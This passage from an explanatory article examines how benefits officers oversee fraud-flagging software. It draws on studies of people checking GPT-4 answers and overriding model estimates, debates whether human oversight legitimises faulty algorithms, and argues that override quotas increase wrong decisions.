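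Managers may also read too much into the scores. An officer who catches 7 of 10 planted errors could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Combined results from many officers can show whether the job design is working, but a ranking of individuals would largely reflect luck.

### Will more time help?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has said human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). Protected time should help officers who approve flags because they are too rushed to check them properly, but the second study by Recchia and colleagues shows why it may not be enough.

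They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects as before. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was, read an answer with reasons from OpenAI's GPT-4, and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final estimate. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. About half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

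People with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of these ten did better than all 106, though two did very badly.

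Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. The pattern remained when Recchia and colleagues offered some of them $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that finding support for any part of an answer made people more confident in the whole answer.

The research time may still have been useful, since participants also grew more confident in GPT-4's correct answers, and the study had no group with less time for comparison. But the result suggests that officers need a reason to look for evidence against the flag, not just more time. An agency could ask them to spend the first few minutes considering how the flag might be wrong. For a mismatched address, they could check when each database was last updated.

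Twenty minutes on each of forty waiting cases would take more than 13 hours. The agency could reserve time for the most doubtful flags and review the others less closely, but any tool that picks out the doubtful ones will also make mistakes. Managers may also raise targets if the process gets faster. Extra time helps an officer who has already found the error only if rejecting the flag takes longer than confirming it.

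### Who owns the decision?

Telling officers that a decision is theirs should help those who think the software, the agency or an appeals panel is responsible. The best evidence for this is the reminder in the beetle experiments, which did not involve AI-assisted work. Officers also need a meaningful choice, which the drone overseers in the study by Faas and colleagues lacked because they had only one option.

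The officer shouldn't be the only person responsible for the software's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues accept that several people can be responsible for the same risk if each has the necessary power, knowledge and self-control. A manager who knows that the software mishandles recent house moves, and who could have it repaired, shares responsibility for the wrong flags that result. So an agency needs to name an officer who decides each claim and a manager who must deal with repeated faults and has the authority to suspend the software. Without that manager, the officer will keep rejecting the same mistaken flag every week.

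This gives managers less freedom, because they can no longer treat each wrong flag as an officer's mistake. It fails if the agency uses the officer's name only to find someone to blame, which is less likely under process accountability.

### Why can more overrides make decisions worse?

The number of overrides is a bad target for an agency checking whether its redesign of the job worked, even though overrides are the easiest thing to count. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) describes an experiment in which people constantly overrode recommendations and made their decisions slightly less accurate by doing so.

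The 292 participants, many of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school pupils had ranked in a maths test. They saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the estimate unchanged, while 184 could adjust it.

People who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust the estimate raised that by about 7 percentage points. People with this option adjusted 63% of the estimates they received, and their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't make adjustments. They were slightly less likely to adjust the least accurate quarter of estimates than the rest (60% against 64%), and they made smaller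 changes when they did.

The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants saw only the information that the model had used. The estimates were probably furthest off for pupils who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing in the profiles would have identified those pupils. A benefits officer who knows about late address updates, by contrast, has information that the software lacks. The experiment is a reason for caution only about reviewers who have nothing to add.

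To find out whether overrides help, an agency has to separate useful ones, which reject a wrong recommendation, from harmful ones, which reject a correct recommendation. If every recommendation is either right or wrong, then

wrong final decisions = wrong recommendations − useful overrides + harmful overrides

Suppose the software flags 1,000 claims and 50 of the flags are wrong. Officers override 40 flags, 30 of which are wrong. A new manager thinks 40 overrides looks like rubber-stamping and demands 100. The officers now have to reject 60 more flags, although only 20 of the 960 they had confirmed are wrong. If they picked at random, they would find about one of these 20. Suppose they do much better and find 10.

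| Arrangement | Useful overrides | Harmful overrides | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the flags | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Officers override when they see fit | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Officers must override 100 flags | 40 | 60 | 70 |

With the quota, officers catch more of the software's errors than before, but the agency makes more wrong decisions than it would with no reviewers.

Wrongly stopping a family's only income could do more harm than paying a fraudulent claim for another month. The 60 extra overrides prevent 10 wrongly stopped payments and let through 50 fraudulent claims, so they are worthwhile only if a wrongly stopped payment is more than five times as bad as a fraudulent claim let through. An agency that believes this can tell officers to reject a flag at a lower level of doubt. An override quota is a poor substitute, because it requires the same number of overrides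 even from an officer whose cases contain no errors. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel needed, and a quota would give every officer a reason to override unnecessarily.

To count useful and harmful overrides, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of both confirmed and rejected flags, because its log alone isn't enough and appeals miss claimants who never complain. If officers have also recorded their doubts in confidence, the agency can count the wrong flags that they doubted but confirmed anyway. If the new design is working, that number should fall and the number of harmful overrides should not rise much.

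### Could oversight make bad software look acceptable?

Green raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies. Green argues that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms because a government can point to the human reviewer without fixing the software, leaving frontline staff to take the blame for errors. Green would instead require institutions to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that people can actually oversee it, before they rely on oversight as a safeguard.

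Sele and Chugunova's experiment fits this worry, since letting people adjust the model's estimates made them more willing to choose the model but made the results slightly worse. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). But they were choosing between two sources of estimates for a small payment, which is quite different from a public accepting a government's fraud software.

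Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that operators have caught automated errors in several studies. They think it is unwise to dismiss oversight, or to write it into law, before anyone has settled what makes it effective. This is a fair answer to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but a weaker answer to the claim about legitimacy, because an agency could meet all four of their conditions and still use its officers to defend software that it should have scrapped.

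An agency can improve the job's design and still meet Green's demand for evidence, for example by counting useful and harmful overrides. It could run the software on old claims with known outcomes, have officers review the flags under realistic conditions, and publish both counts before the flags affect any payments. If the officers' final decisions include as many errors as the software would have made alone, the agency can't honestly call the officers a safeguard. If most of their useful overrides concern people who have just moved house, the agency should fix the address matching instead of waiting for an officer to object.
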